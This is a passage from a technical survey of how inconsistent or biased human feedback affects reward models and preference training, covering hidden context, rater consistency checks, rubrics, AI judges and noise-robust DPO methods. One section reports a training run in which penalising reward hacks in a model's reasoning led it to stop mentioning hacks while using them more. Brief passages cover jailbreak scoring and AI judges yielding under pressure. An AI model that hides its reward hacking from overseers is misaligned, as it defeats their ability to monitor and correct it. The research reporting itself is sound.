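Everything so far assumes that errors are independent of the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when feedback depends on hidden context, meaning something the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is, what instructions she had, or the day of the week.

Suppose the manager's assistant can write three kinds of summary. A lists every open task, B covers the main results and deadlines, and C is a single line. In 60% of weeks the summary is for her team, and she ranks the options A, B, C. In the other 40% it is for her boss, who hates long lists, and she ranks them B, C, A. She never makes a mistake, but the log doesn't record who the summary was for.

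Across all weeks, A beats B 60% of the time and also beats C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C. The average win rates are:

- A: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (0.4 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.2

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by average win rate if raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. So B comes first, even though the manager chooses A over B most of the time.

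Solving the Bradley–Terry equations for this example puts B 0.31 points above A and 1.55 above C. The fitted probabilities are wrong for every pair:

| Comparison | How often she makes this choice | What the fitted scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A million more labels would give more precise estimates of the same scores. DPO minimises the same loss, so its model would imply scores in the same order.

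The winner depends on which other answers are in the pool. If the developer had left out C, A would come first instead of B. B may still be a reasonable choice, since it is never the worst option and a boss who gets a list of 60 tasks may mind more than a team that gets a decent summary without the list. But the ranking doesn't measure how much anyone minds.

Ideally, the system would write A for the team and B for the boss. To do that, it needs information about the audience, which cleaning the labels cannot supply. Cleaning could also make things worse. If the developer repeated the A–B question in randomly chosen weeks, the manager would give the same answer only 52% of the time, so a filter that removes inconsistent raters would remove the manager, who had made no errors.

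Hidden context doesn't always change the order in which the fitted scores rank answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual distributions, the scores rank answers by their average value if the context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer. For example, a rater who misjudges every summary by a random amount, with no tendency to misjudge long ones more, doesn't change the order. This result doesn't cover the manager's case, because the audience affects the long list far more than the other two summaries.

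### When most people care a little

The same mathematics applies when the hidden context is the rater's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences teaches the chatbot to leave it out. This benefits most users slightly, but poorer students may miss the information that would have made college affordable.

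For example, suppose 20% of users are poor and gain 10 points each from the information, while the other 80% lose one point each to annoyance. Including it gains an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user. But the answer that includes it loses 80% of comparisons, so its fitted score is 1.39 points lower than the other answer's. Every label is honest and accurate, yet the comparisons don't record that one group cares ten times as much as the other.

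Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone. Asking people to score answers separately would help in principle, because the average of honest scores reflects how much people care. But it would also give more influence to people with extreme views and make exaggeration more rewarding.

Raters still have a reason to misreport when they give comparisons. If the manager's two rankings came from two groups of raters, the 60% who like A best could make A win by falsely ranking B last. B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would come first with 0.6.

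### Two honest goals in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in the Anthropic dataset that Wu later used. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. Developers often train a reward model on both halves together without labeling which criterion the rater used.

They trained a reward model on each half and a third on both. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

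| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The two goals conflict on these prompts, and a model that gives each answer a single score has to trade one off against the other with no information that there are two. Any method of averaging would probably produce a result between those of the two specialised models, so this isn't a specific test of the Borda result. It does show that a developer can create contradictory feedback by merging two sets of labels that each make sense on their own. As training data for the reward model, the merged labels are much like those from a single set of raters who keep changing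 their minds.

### A consistent signal for the wrong thing

Bad feedback sometimes comes from software errors rather than from people. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar accident at Google. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reasoning models often write out their plans before they answer, so a penalty on that text can train them to stop mentioning a hack, whether or not they stop using it.

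The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

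The 61% fall may overstate how complete the concealment was. If hacks became 26% more common overall, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 0.112 to 0.46 (1.26 × 0.364) per hack at the start, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%, from 0.89 to 0.80. This calculation is rough because the 26% increase was in suspicious features of solutions, not confirmed hacks.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks, though it comes from two small runs.

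The penalty in this case was presumably more consistent than any human rater, and repeated measurements would have agreed closely. But it discouraged the visible sign of a problem more effectively than the problem itself, much as the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update rewarded users' approval of an answer rather than its quality. A loss function that corrects for random label flips would have made no difference, because there were none. The remedy was to stop grading the reasoning, and someone had to compare what the model wrote with what it did to find that out.

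## How can feedback be collected more reliably?

A developer can measure most kinds of inconsistency by adding a few per cent more questions to an ordinary labelling job. It is harder to tell whether raters have understood the question, and some popular ways of raising agreement between raters hide misunderstandings.

### A collection procedure

A small pilot can expose missing rules before the main job starts. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), raters tried about 50 items, and the researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines before five people labelled each item in the main dataset. The developer can then build these checks into the job:

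| Step | What the developer does | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random order | Shuffles the items separately for each rater | Order effects and fatigue, because an item comes early for some raters and late for others |
| 2. "No preference" option | Lets raters decline to choose | Indifference that a forced choice would record as a preference |
| 3. Hidden repeats | Shows some items again, unchanged and without warning | Random error, or drift if most changes go the same way |
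| 4. Swapped repeats | Shows some pairs again with left and right reversed | A habit of favouring one side |
| 5. Reworded repeats | Asks about some items again in different words | Preferences that depend on the wording |
| 6. Second look | Shows raters some of their own labels and asks if they stand by them | Slips, and rules that raters have since refined |

The unchanged repeats provide a baseline for the swapped and reworded ones. If raters give the same answer to 75% of unchanged repeats and 70% of swapped ones, position explains only about five of the 30 points of inconsistency on swapped items. Without the baseline, a developer might attribute all 30 to position. Someone also has to check that each reworded item still has the same meaning.

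Raters in a hurry can abuse the "no preference" option, so it helps to compare how often each person uses it. Someone who chooses it for 40% of pairs when others choose it for 10% may be doing so to save effort.

### What repeats miss

Asking raters the same question twice can't detect a rater who misunderstands it in the same way each time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people checking the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One marks it true twice and the other, who lacks medical knowledge, marks it false twice, so both have perfect retest agreement.

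Comparing groups of raters can expose a difference in interpretation, but it doesn't show which group is right. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot in which crowd workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. The workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official labels. The team never found out why and abandoned that set of labels.

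A newcomer can reveal rules that experienced raters share but haven't written down. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater barely agreed with two returning ones on whether a text was stigmatising (agreement scores of 0.08 and 0.11, where 0 is chance). The team discussed the disagreements and revised its guidelines. The newcomer may have been careless, but a developer who used only the returning raters would have had no reason to check the guidelines.

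Interviews can show what a rater thinks the question means. Kutlu and colleagues cite studies in which researchers interviewed people who judge search results, or asked them to think aloud while judging. Research on why such raters disagree has found ambiguous topic descriptions and different ideas of relevance, as well as mistakes. A few interviews may be enough to find a common misreading, especially if the developer picks raters who consistently disagree with each other.

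Patterns in the labels are poor evidence of why raters disagree. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* treats the disagreement that remained after its pilot as real, partly because all five raters gave different labels only about 1% of the time. But if a guideline had two plausible readings, raters would split 3–2 or 4–1, and five different labels would still be rare.

### How many repeats are enough?

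Suppose a developer has a budget for 10,000 comparisons and uses 500 for hidden repeats. If 75% of the repeats match, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points. The repeats use 5% of the budget, although they also provide second votes on 500 items. Halving the margin would take 2,000 repeats.

This calculation treats the repeats as independent, but some raters are more consistent than others. If true consistency varies across raters with a standard deviation of ten points, the margin is about 4.6 points when 50 raters do ten repeats each, and about 7.2 when ten raters do 50 each. The repeats are therefore better spread over many people. But ten repeats provide almost no information about one person, because the margin for an individual is about 27 points. Some training methods estimate each rater's reliability from ordinary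 labels instead of repeats.

The delay before repeating an item is a compromise. Raters may remember a recent item, but after several weeks some will have changed their minds and others won't come back. If the raters who return are 75% consistent and an equal number who don't would have been 65% consistent, the true figure is 70%. To see whether agreement falls over time, a developer could repeat 250 items in the same session and 250 two weeks later. The measured difference would have a margin of error of about 7.6 percentage points, so she could easily miss a modest effect of memory.

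Bringing experts back to repeat their judgments is expensive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) valued the time of the lawyers who judged AI-written legal work at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they were recruited. Each comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, so repeating 500 of them would cost roughly $2,000 to $16,000, not counting the effort of getting busy people to return.

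The antithesis study, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, tested each rater's consistency with 80 repeated items. It took 40 from early in each of two batches and showed them again later under new identifiers. The first rater changed 19 labels, which gives 76% retest agreement, with a margin of error of about nine points. That may be no higher than the agreement between the two raters, which was 73.6%.

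Eighty repeats can detect only strong drift. Even if all 19 changes had been switches between the same two labels, at least 15 would have had to go in the same direction to be statistically significant.

The repeated items also stayed within a batch, so they couldn't show changes between batches. In a separate set labelled later, the first rater found 17.9% of phrases from 2026 papers annoying, up from 11.5%. The researchers suggest the rater could have become more sensitive. Repeating some items across batches would test this directly. It would also have helped Abdulmumin and colleagues, whose student raters agreed less in later batches, see which raters had changed their standards.

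### A second look at one's own labels

In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. Two months later, they read all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense. They upheld 88.6% of their own.

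In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. Given the first sentence, two raters said the second could be true or false, one said it was true, and one said it was false. On review, the raters who had answered "true" and "false" both rejected their own explanations. Simply asking them to label the pair again might have shown that they changed their answers, but not that they thought their first answers were mistaken.

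The review didn't resolve every disagreement, since two other raters accepted the explanation for "false" that its writer had rejected. Raters were also reluctant to reject their own "left open" labels. Of the 153 explanations for this label that failed either test, 92 failed only because other raters rejected them.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that raters identified errors in 37.6% of items, a figure that seems to include every item with at least one explanation that its writer rejected. Under the paper's own, stricter definition, a label is an error only if none of the people who gave it stand by their explanations. That makes 129 of the 878 labels errors, affecting at most 25.8% of items.

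Agreement between raters rose to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels upheld by the raters who wrote them, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other raters accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. Raters also reread their own explanations alongside everyone else's, so some may have been persuaded to change their minds rather than noticing a mistake. Showing each person only their own label first would separate corrected mistakes from persuasion.

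### Items, raters and circumstances

Chew and colleagues propose a statistical model for finding out where inconsistent labels come from. In simplified form:

log-odds of a correct label = baseline + item difficulty + rater bias + situational noise

Item difficulty affects everyone who labels the item, while rater bias affects one person's labels across many items. Situational noise comes from temporary influences, such as tiredness or distraction. If difficult items are the main problem, a developer should clarify the items or the instructions. If the main problem is stable differences between raters, she should record who gave each label and consider keeping the disagreement in the data. To measure situational noise, she needs the same raters to label some items more than once.

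Chew and colleagues applied the model to the VariErr data and found that the main source of variation in errors depended on what they counted as correct. When they measured errors against the consensus, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between raters (0.30) or between the two rounds (0.22). When they counted an explanation as an error if its own rater later rejected it, errors hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied greatly between raters (1.19). A typical rater rejects about 7% of their own explanations, and a rater one standard deviation higher rejects about 21%.

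Chew and colleagues conclude that the raters had stable differences in interpretation. But a person who rejects many of her own explanations may have been careless in the first round or strict in the second. Another of their models, fitted to judgements of everyone's explanations, suggests strictness, because the judgements depended heavily on who was judging (1.08) and hardly at all on who had written the explanation (0.13). With only four raters, all these estimates are rough. Chew and colleagues also warn that two people can agree consistently because they share a shortcut, which the model can't distinguish from a shared interpretation.

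### Turning disagreement into rules

Revolt, a system built by Chang and colleagues, extends structured labelling of doubtful items from one person to a crowd. It uses disagreements between workers to find ambiguous concepts and group related items, and the developer then chooses a label for each group. In experiments, it produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines. It cost more than ordinary crowdsourcing, but a developer who later changes her mind about whether cat posters count as cats can reuse the groups without paying for new labels.

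Discussion can also help raters reach the right answer when there is one. *Cicero* (2018) reports that crowd workers who argued over several turns were much more accurate on two difficult text tasks than workers using earlier methods with less back-and-forth. A worker who has noticed something the others missed can explain it, which a majority vote doesn't allow.

On questions of judgement, a group may drop the minority view. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Working alone, half of them called certain sentences ableist but not anti-autistic. Working together, the group called all of those sentences explicitly anti-autistic. The raters also said they felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others. Measuring agreement within the group couldn't have revealed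 this, because a group that gives one shared answer always agrees with itself.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) uses discussion more selectively. The system picks items where uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement rather than ambiguity, and asks participants to write a guideline for similar cases. A developer could test the guideline by having the same participants label new items alone. If they only went along with the group, their labels should still differ.

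The same test is useful after training. In *DeliChess* (2026), 12 trainee raters matched a set of reference labels 65.4% of the time at first and 92.3% after seeing the reference labels and revising their answers. The paper warns against reading the higher figure as independent agreement, since it measures how far the raters moved towards answers they had been shown.

### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. It can define "clear" or "complete" before raters start, and it lets a developer see which criterion caused a disagreement, but it can also omit criteria that matter.

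Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers judge answers more reliably by comparing them in pairs or by scoring them with expert-written rubrics. They prompted a language model to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then asked 51 lawyers to score some answers and compare others. The lawyers put the better answer first 66.9% of the time when comparing pairs and 54.2% of the time when using rubrics, and the comparisons took less than half as long.

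Much of the advantage may have come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers regenerated some of the weaker answers to make them longer than the better ones, and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without that share, the comparisons would have been right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the rubrics. This adjustment may overcorrect, since a thorough legal answer often has to be long. The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the differences being tested, since about three quarters of their criteria gave two answers of different quality the same score.

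A bad rubric can be worse than none, because it gives everyone the same wrong instructions. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people chose the better answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61% of the time with rubrics written by a language model. *C2* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI judges. Good rubrics raised one model's accuracy from 61.0% to 74.7%, and poor ones lowered it to 49.3%. The *C2* comparison exaggerates what a developer could gain, because the researchers graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated answers already known to be better from those known to be worse.

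### Reasons before choices

Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose, since people readily justify choices they never made. Wu hasn't tested this, but there is good evidence that asking raters to support their judgments in some way makes them more careful.

In their main experiment, Kutlu and colleagues asked some workers to paste in two or three sentences from a web page that supported their judgement of its relevance. Agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79, and the accuracy of a single judgement rose from 65% to 80%, even though the researchers didn't use the excerpts to calculate these figures. Experienced workers took 29 seconds per page with the excerpt and 27 without it.

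When another worker reviewed the judgement and excerpt, accuracy reached 85%. A majority vote of five workers who gave no excerpts was about as accurate (84%), but took 135 seconds of work instead of 55. Agreement among reviewers was even higher (0.85), but this may be partly because they had all seen the same first answer, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence that the method works.

These workers could point to a passage that settled the question, but it is less clear what a rater should paste in to show that one poem is better than another. The paper also doesn't say whether workers chose the excerpt before or after the label.

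### AI judges

A language model can apply a rubric thousands of times without tiring, and its scores tend to be consistent. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that GPT-4o's essay scores under two kinds of edited rubric agreed with each other more closely (0.75 to 0.82) than human scores did under the original rubrics (0.59 to 0.68). The paper suggests this is because one model produced both sets of AI scores, while different people produced the human ones.

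*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that rubrics help AI judges match human preferences, and help small models most. But a judge that matches people on a coarse question can still miss finer distinctions. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a model agreed with a human about whether a text contained a correction more often than a second human did (0.76 against 0.68), but less often on a five-level scale. A developer who checked only the yes/no answers would think the model was the better rater.

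AI judges can also be too easily swayed. Wu told 15 models, falsely but calmly, that they had chosen the other answer, and nine of them almost always objected. But under explicit pressure to change its answer, the median model gave in 91% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a judge that discusses its verdicts with users or other models, but it matters less for one that labels each pair once.

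Combining AI and human judgements works best when their errors are independent. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) keeps only the pairs where a human confirms the automatic preference. Suppose the software and the human are each right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, they agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of those labels are right. If the human copies the software half the time, they agree on 84% of pairs, but only 86% of those labels are right. Either way, the finished dataset shows perfect agreement and leaves out many of the hard cases.

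Human agreement is also a misleading target for a model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons and treats this as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. But two people who both make mistakes agree with each other less often than either would agree with a perfect judge. If every comparison were equally hard, 71.4% agreement would mean that each expert picked the generally preferred answer about 83% of the time. A model that always picked that answer would therefore match a single expert about 83% of the time. The paper's own model, at 65.7%, may have much more room to improve than the 71.4% limit implies.

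AI judges may be more useful for deciding which items people should examine. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had several models label the same conversations, then gave experts the ones the models disagreed on. The experts couldn't see which label had caused a conversation to be selected, and they had to choose a label and explain it before a model revised the rules. Models that make the same mistake won't disagree, so a developer should also give the experts some conversations that every model labeled the same way.

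## Which training methods tolerate unreliable feedback?

Some feedback will be wrong, however carefully a developer collects it. Several training methods can compensate, but each assumes a particular kind of error, such as randomly flipped labels or drift over time. These methods work well in experiments where researchers add exactly that kind of error to the data. On ordinary human labels, the gains are usually a few percentage points.

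Some wrong labels need no special treatment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless label. Performance still followed much the same trend as with noiseless labels, though averaging out the noise probably takes more comparisons. The ordinary loss already allows for this randomness, so the methods below target errors it doesn't allow for.

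### Random flips

Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same flip rate, ε, and mixes in a little of the opposite label:

L(smoothed) = (1 − ε) L(chosen) + ε L(rejected)

L(chosen) is the DPO loss with the recorded label, and L(rejected) is the loss with that label reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead:

L(robust) = [(1 − ε) L(chosen) − ε L(rejected)] / (1 − 2ε)

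On average, this equals the loss that clean labels would have given. To see why, let a be the loss for the label the rater intended and b the loss for its opposite. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is right, and the numerator is (1 − ε)a − εb. With probability ε it is wrong, so a and b swap places. The average numerator is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)a − εb] + ε[(1 − ε)b − εa] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]a = (1 − 2ε)a

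The b terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves a.

Suppose 15% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.15) and the loss is 0.3 when the label matches the intended choice (a) and 1.4 when it doesn't (b). These are roughly the losses when the model gives the intended choice a 75% probability. The corrected loss is 0.064 for a right label and 1.636 for a flipped one, so the average is 0.85 × 0.064 + 0.15 × 1.636 = 0.3, the same as with clean labels. Without correction, the average would be 0.465. With label smoothing it would be 0.58, because smoothing has the same effect as flipping 15% of the labels a second time, which raises the effective flip rate to 25.5%.

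Label smoothing discourages overconfidence because its loss on a single label is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice an 85% probability. The robust loss on a single label falls without limit as the model becomes more certain of that choice, and only conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the model's confidence. A large model that memorises its training data could therefore become far too confident. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming limits on the model's parameters.

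The developer also has to guess ε. If her guess is g, the average corrected loss is

[(1 − ε − g)a + (ε − g)b] / (1 − 2g)

In the example, a guess of 5% gives 0.42 and a guess of 25% gives 0.08. When the guess is too high, b has a negative coefficient, so the model can lower its loss by making the opposite choice ever less likely. Suppose raters really prefer A 90% of the time, and a 15% flip rate reduces this to 78% in the data:

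| Guessed flip rate | Preference for A that training recovers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 15% (correct) | 90% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 25% | None (the formula gives 106%, so the score gap grows without limit) |

Guessing a low flip rate is therefore safer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the rate at 5% to 20% for most real labelling. A flip rate of 14.6% would explain 75% retest agreement and falls within that range, but a developer who used it would probably overcorrect, because some of the reversals on retest are ordinary randomness that the Bradley–Terry model already covers.

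Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. A sentiment classifier gave the reviews from robust DPO an average score of 0.99, the same as for DPO with clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. When the researchers instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87 and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

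The researchers also used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without flipping any more labels. With Llama-2-7B, DPO improved the win rate by 45.8% over the model before preference training, label smoothing by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. The figures for GPT-2 Large were 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%. Language models judged the answers. The researchers tried four flip-rate settings for robust DPO and found that 10% worked best. They used the same setting for label smoothing, although label smoothing might have done better with a different one.

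The best setting for ε, the assumed flip rate, is 10%. Agreement on this dataset is 63%, which would imply a flip rate of about 25%. The best setting may be much lower because overestimating ε does more harm than underestimating it, or because much of the disagreement isn't due to flips.

### Flips that depend on the item

Raters are probably more likely to slip when they compare two long, dense answers than two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each pair:

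ε(x) = σ(w · h(x) + w₀)

Here h(x) is a list of the pair's features, and w and w₀ are numbers that the method learns. The features are the answers' lengths, how predictable the language model finds the text, and the scores that the model implies for them. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice before any flip, the loss is

−log[ (1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x)(1 − p) ]

Training alternates between improving the flip estimates and improving the language model. The researchers call the method FA-DPO, for flipping-aware DPO. At a flip rate of 15%, the methods push the model towards the recorded choice with these strengths:

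| Model's probability for the recorded choice | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

FA-DPO largely ignores a label that strongly contradicts the model's current preference, while robust DPO makes its largest updates on such labels. Ignoring the label makes sense if the model's preference is right, but the label may be the correction the model needs. If an assistant strongly favored long summaries, FA-DPO could treat the manager's complaints about them as labeling errors. The method therefore depends on how well the model and flip estimates are set up before they are trained together. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% when Xu and colleagues trained the flip estimates first, and 77–85% when they didn't.

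They compared FA-DPO with DPO, label smoothing, robust DPO and two other variants called SimPO and ROPO. With 40% of labels flipped, the results were:

| Model and data | Accuracy, best rival | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, best rival | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 54.1% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 62.0% | 98.8% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 66.6% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
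| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 64.4% | 78.5% | 45.0% | 59.0% |

FA-DPO's accuracy with Llama was almost the same with 20% of pairs flipped (78.8%) as with 40%, probably because the flips followed a fixed rule that FA-DPO could learn and undo. The researchers gave each pair a flip probability using the same kind of formula that FA-DPO fits, then flipped the pairs above 0.8. Human errors are unlikely to be so predictable.

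Without added flips, FA-DPO beat its best rival on UltraFeedback by 2.3 points of accuracy but had a slightly lower win rate. On HH Golden it led by about 0.4 points on both measures. Neither dataset is a good test of human inconsistency. UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) explains that HH Golden replaces the preferred answers in Anthropic's human data with higher-quality generated ones. A model may be able to recognise those answers by their style, which would explain the accuracy of nearly 99%.

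Estimating flip rates may be unnecessary. The method in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose ranking looks fragile. In tests with artificial flips, it outperformed dedicated noise-robust methods, both when the flips were random and when they favoured shorter answers.

### Raters of unequal reliability

If several people label each item, a developer can estimate who is reliable without knowing the right answers. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, works roughly as follows:

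1. Start with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority votes.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each possible answer when a particular answer is right.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first picks A and the others pick B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so A is 80% likely to be right even though most raters chose B.

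Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to preference training in a method called RGPO. Raters can prefer A, prefer B or call a tie. RGPO drops the pairs that it estimates to be ties and multiplies the loss on each remaining pair by

½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1], where s = 1 − H

H, the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they are evenly split. λ controls how steeply a pair's weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51, so contested pairs still have considerable influence.

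The researchers tested RGPO on real human disagreement, using MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 identified raters, and a version of HelpSteer2 with 11,824 comparisons. The baseline gave every rater an equal vote. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks that compare a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval scores below are adjusted for answer length.

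| Data and model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with RGPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 28.8% | 31.8% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 46.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

RGPO also improved IPO slightly in most tests, and improved SimPO more. When Qwen was trained on MultiPref with SimPO, adding RGPO raised its AlpacaEval score from 73.1% to 80.1%. But even with RGPO, preference training can make a model worse. Qwen scored 49.1% on AlpacaEval before any preference training, and scored lower after DPO on HelpSteer2, with or without RGPO.

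HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list instead, treating all the first ratings as one person's, all the second ratings as another's, and so on for six raters. They argue that position is informative because the positions differ in their average scores and in the gaps between paired answers. But one position may mix careful and careless people, whose differences then average out. The positions could also differ because of how the dataset was assembled, for instance if only contested answers got a fifth rating.

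Most of RGPO's gain seems to come from choosing which pairs to train on. On MultiPref, it treated 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. With Llama and DPO, the AlpacaEval score was 37.5% without the agreement weights but only 35.8% without the reliability estimates. Filtering out pairs that raters had marked as low-confidence gave 36.1%. It would also be useful to test dropping the same number of pairs as RGPO did, but choosing those with the closest votes. If that worked equally well, the developer wouldn't need to know who the raters were.

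Dawid–Skene estimation assumes that each item has one right answer and that raters make their errors independently. A rater with unusual but consistent taste will therefore look unreliable. If three of five raters copy their answers from the same language model, they will agree with each other and look like the most reliable raters in the group.

### Drift

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) handles changing preferences by multiplying the DPO loss on each comparison by a weight that shrinks as the comparison ages. If the weight is multiplied by 0.95 each week, it halves in about 13.5 weeks and falls to about 7% of its original value after a year.

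Discounting older labels wastes data if preferences haven't changed. With the same number of labels in each of 100 weeks, a discount factor of 0.95 per week leaves as much random error as 39 weeks of equally weighted labels, about 1.6 times the error without discounting. But in a test without drift, non-stationary DPO, which discounts older labels, was as accurate as ordinary DPO.

All the drift in the experiments was artificial. In one, the researchers spread 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons over 100 time steps and switched partway from one reward model's labels to another's. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and measured how well it predicted the new preferences. Non-stationary DPO was up to about 20 points more accurate than the baselines when the switch came late and reversed nearly all the labels. It was about as accurate as DPO when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer.

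In another experiment, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for the ordinary methods. Adding the date to the prompt didn't help much.

These changes are far larger than any in the kidney-allocation study, where agreement between a person's sessions fell only slightly over time. In a third set of experiments, the researchers also set the discount using the known date of the change, which a real developer would have to guess.

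### Hidden context

Discounting can't help the manager whose summaries are sometimes for her team and sometimes for her boss, because neither preference is out of date. For cases like this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, s:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(sA² + sB²) )

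Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Another version spreads the probability over a set of evenly spaced scores. Either can produce a warning sign for a whole dataset:

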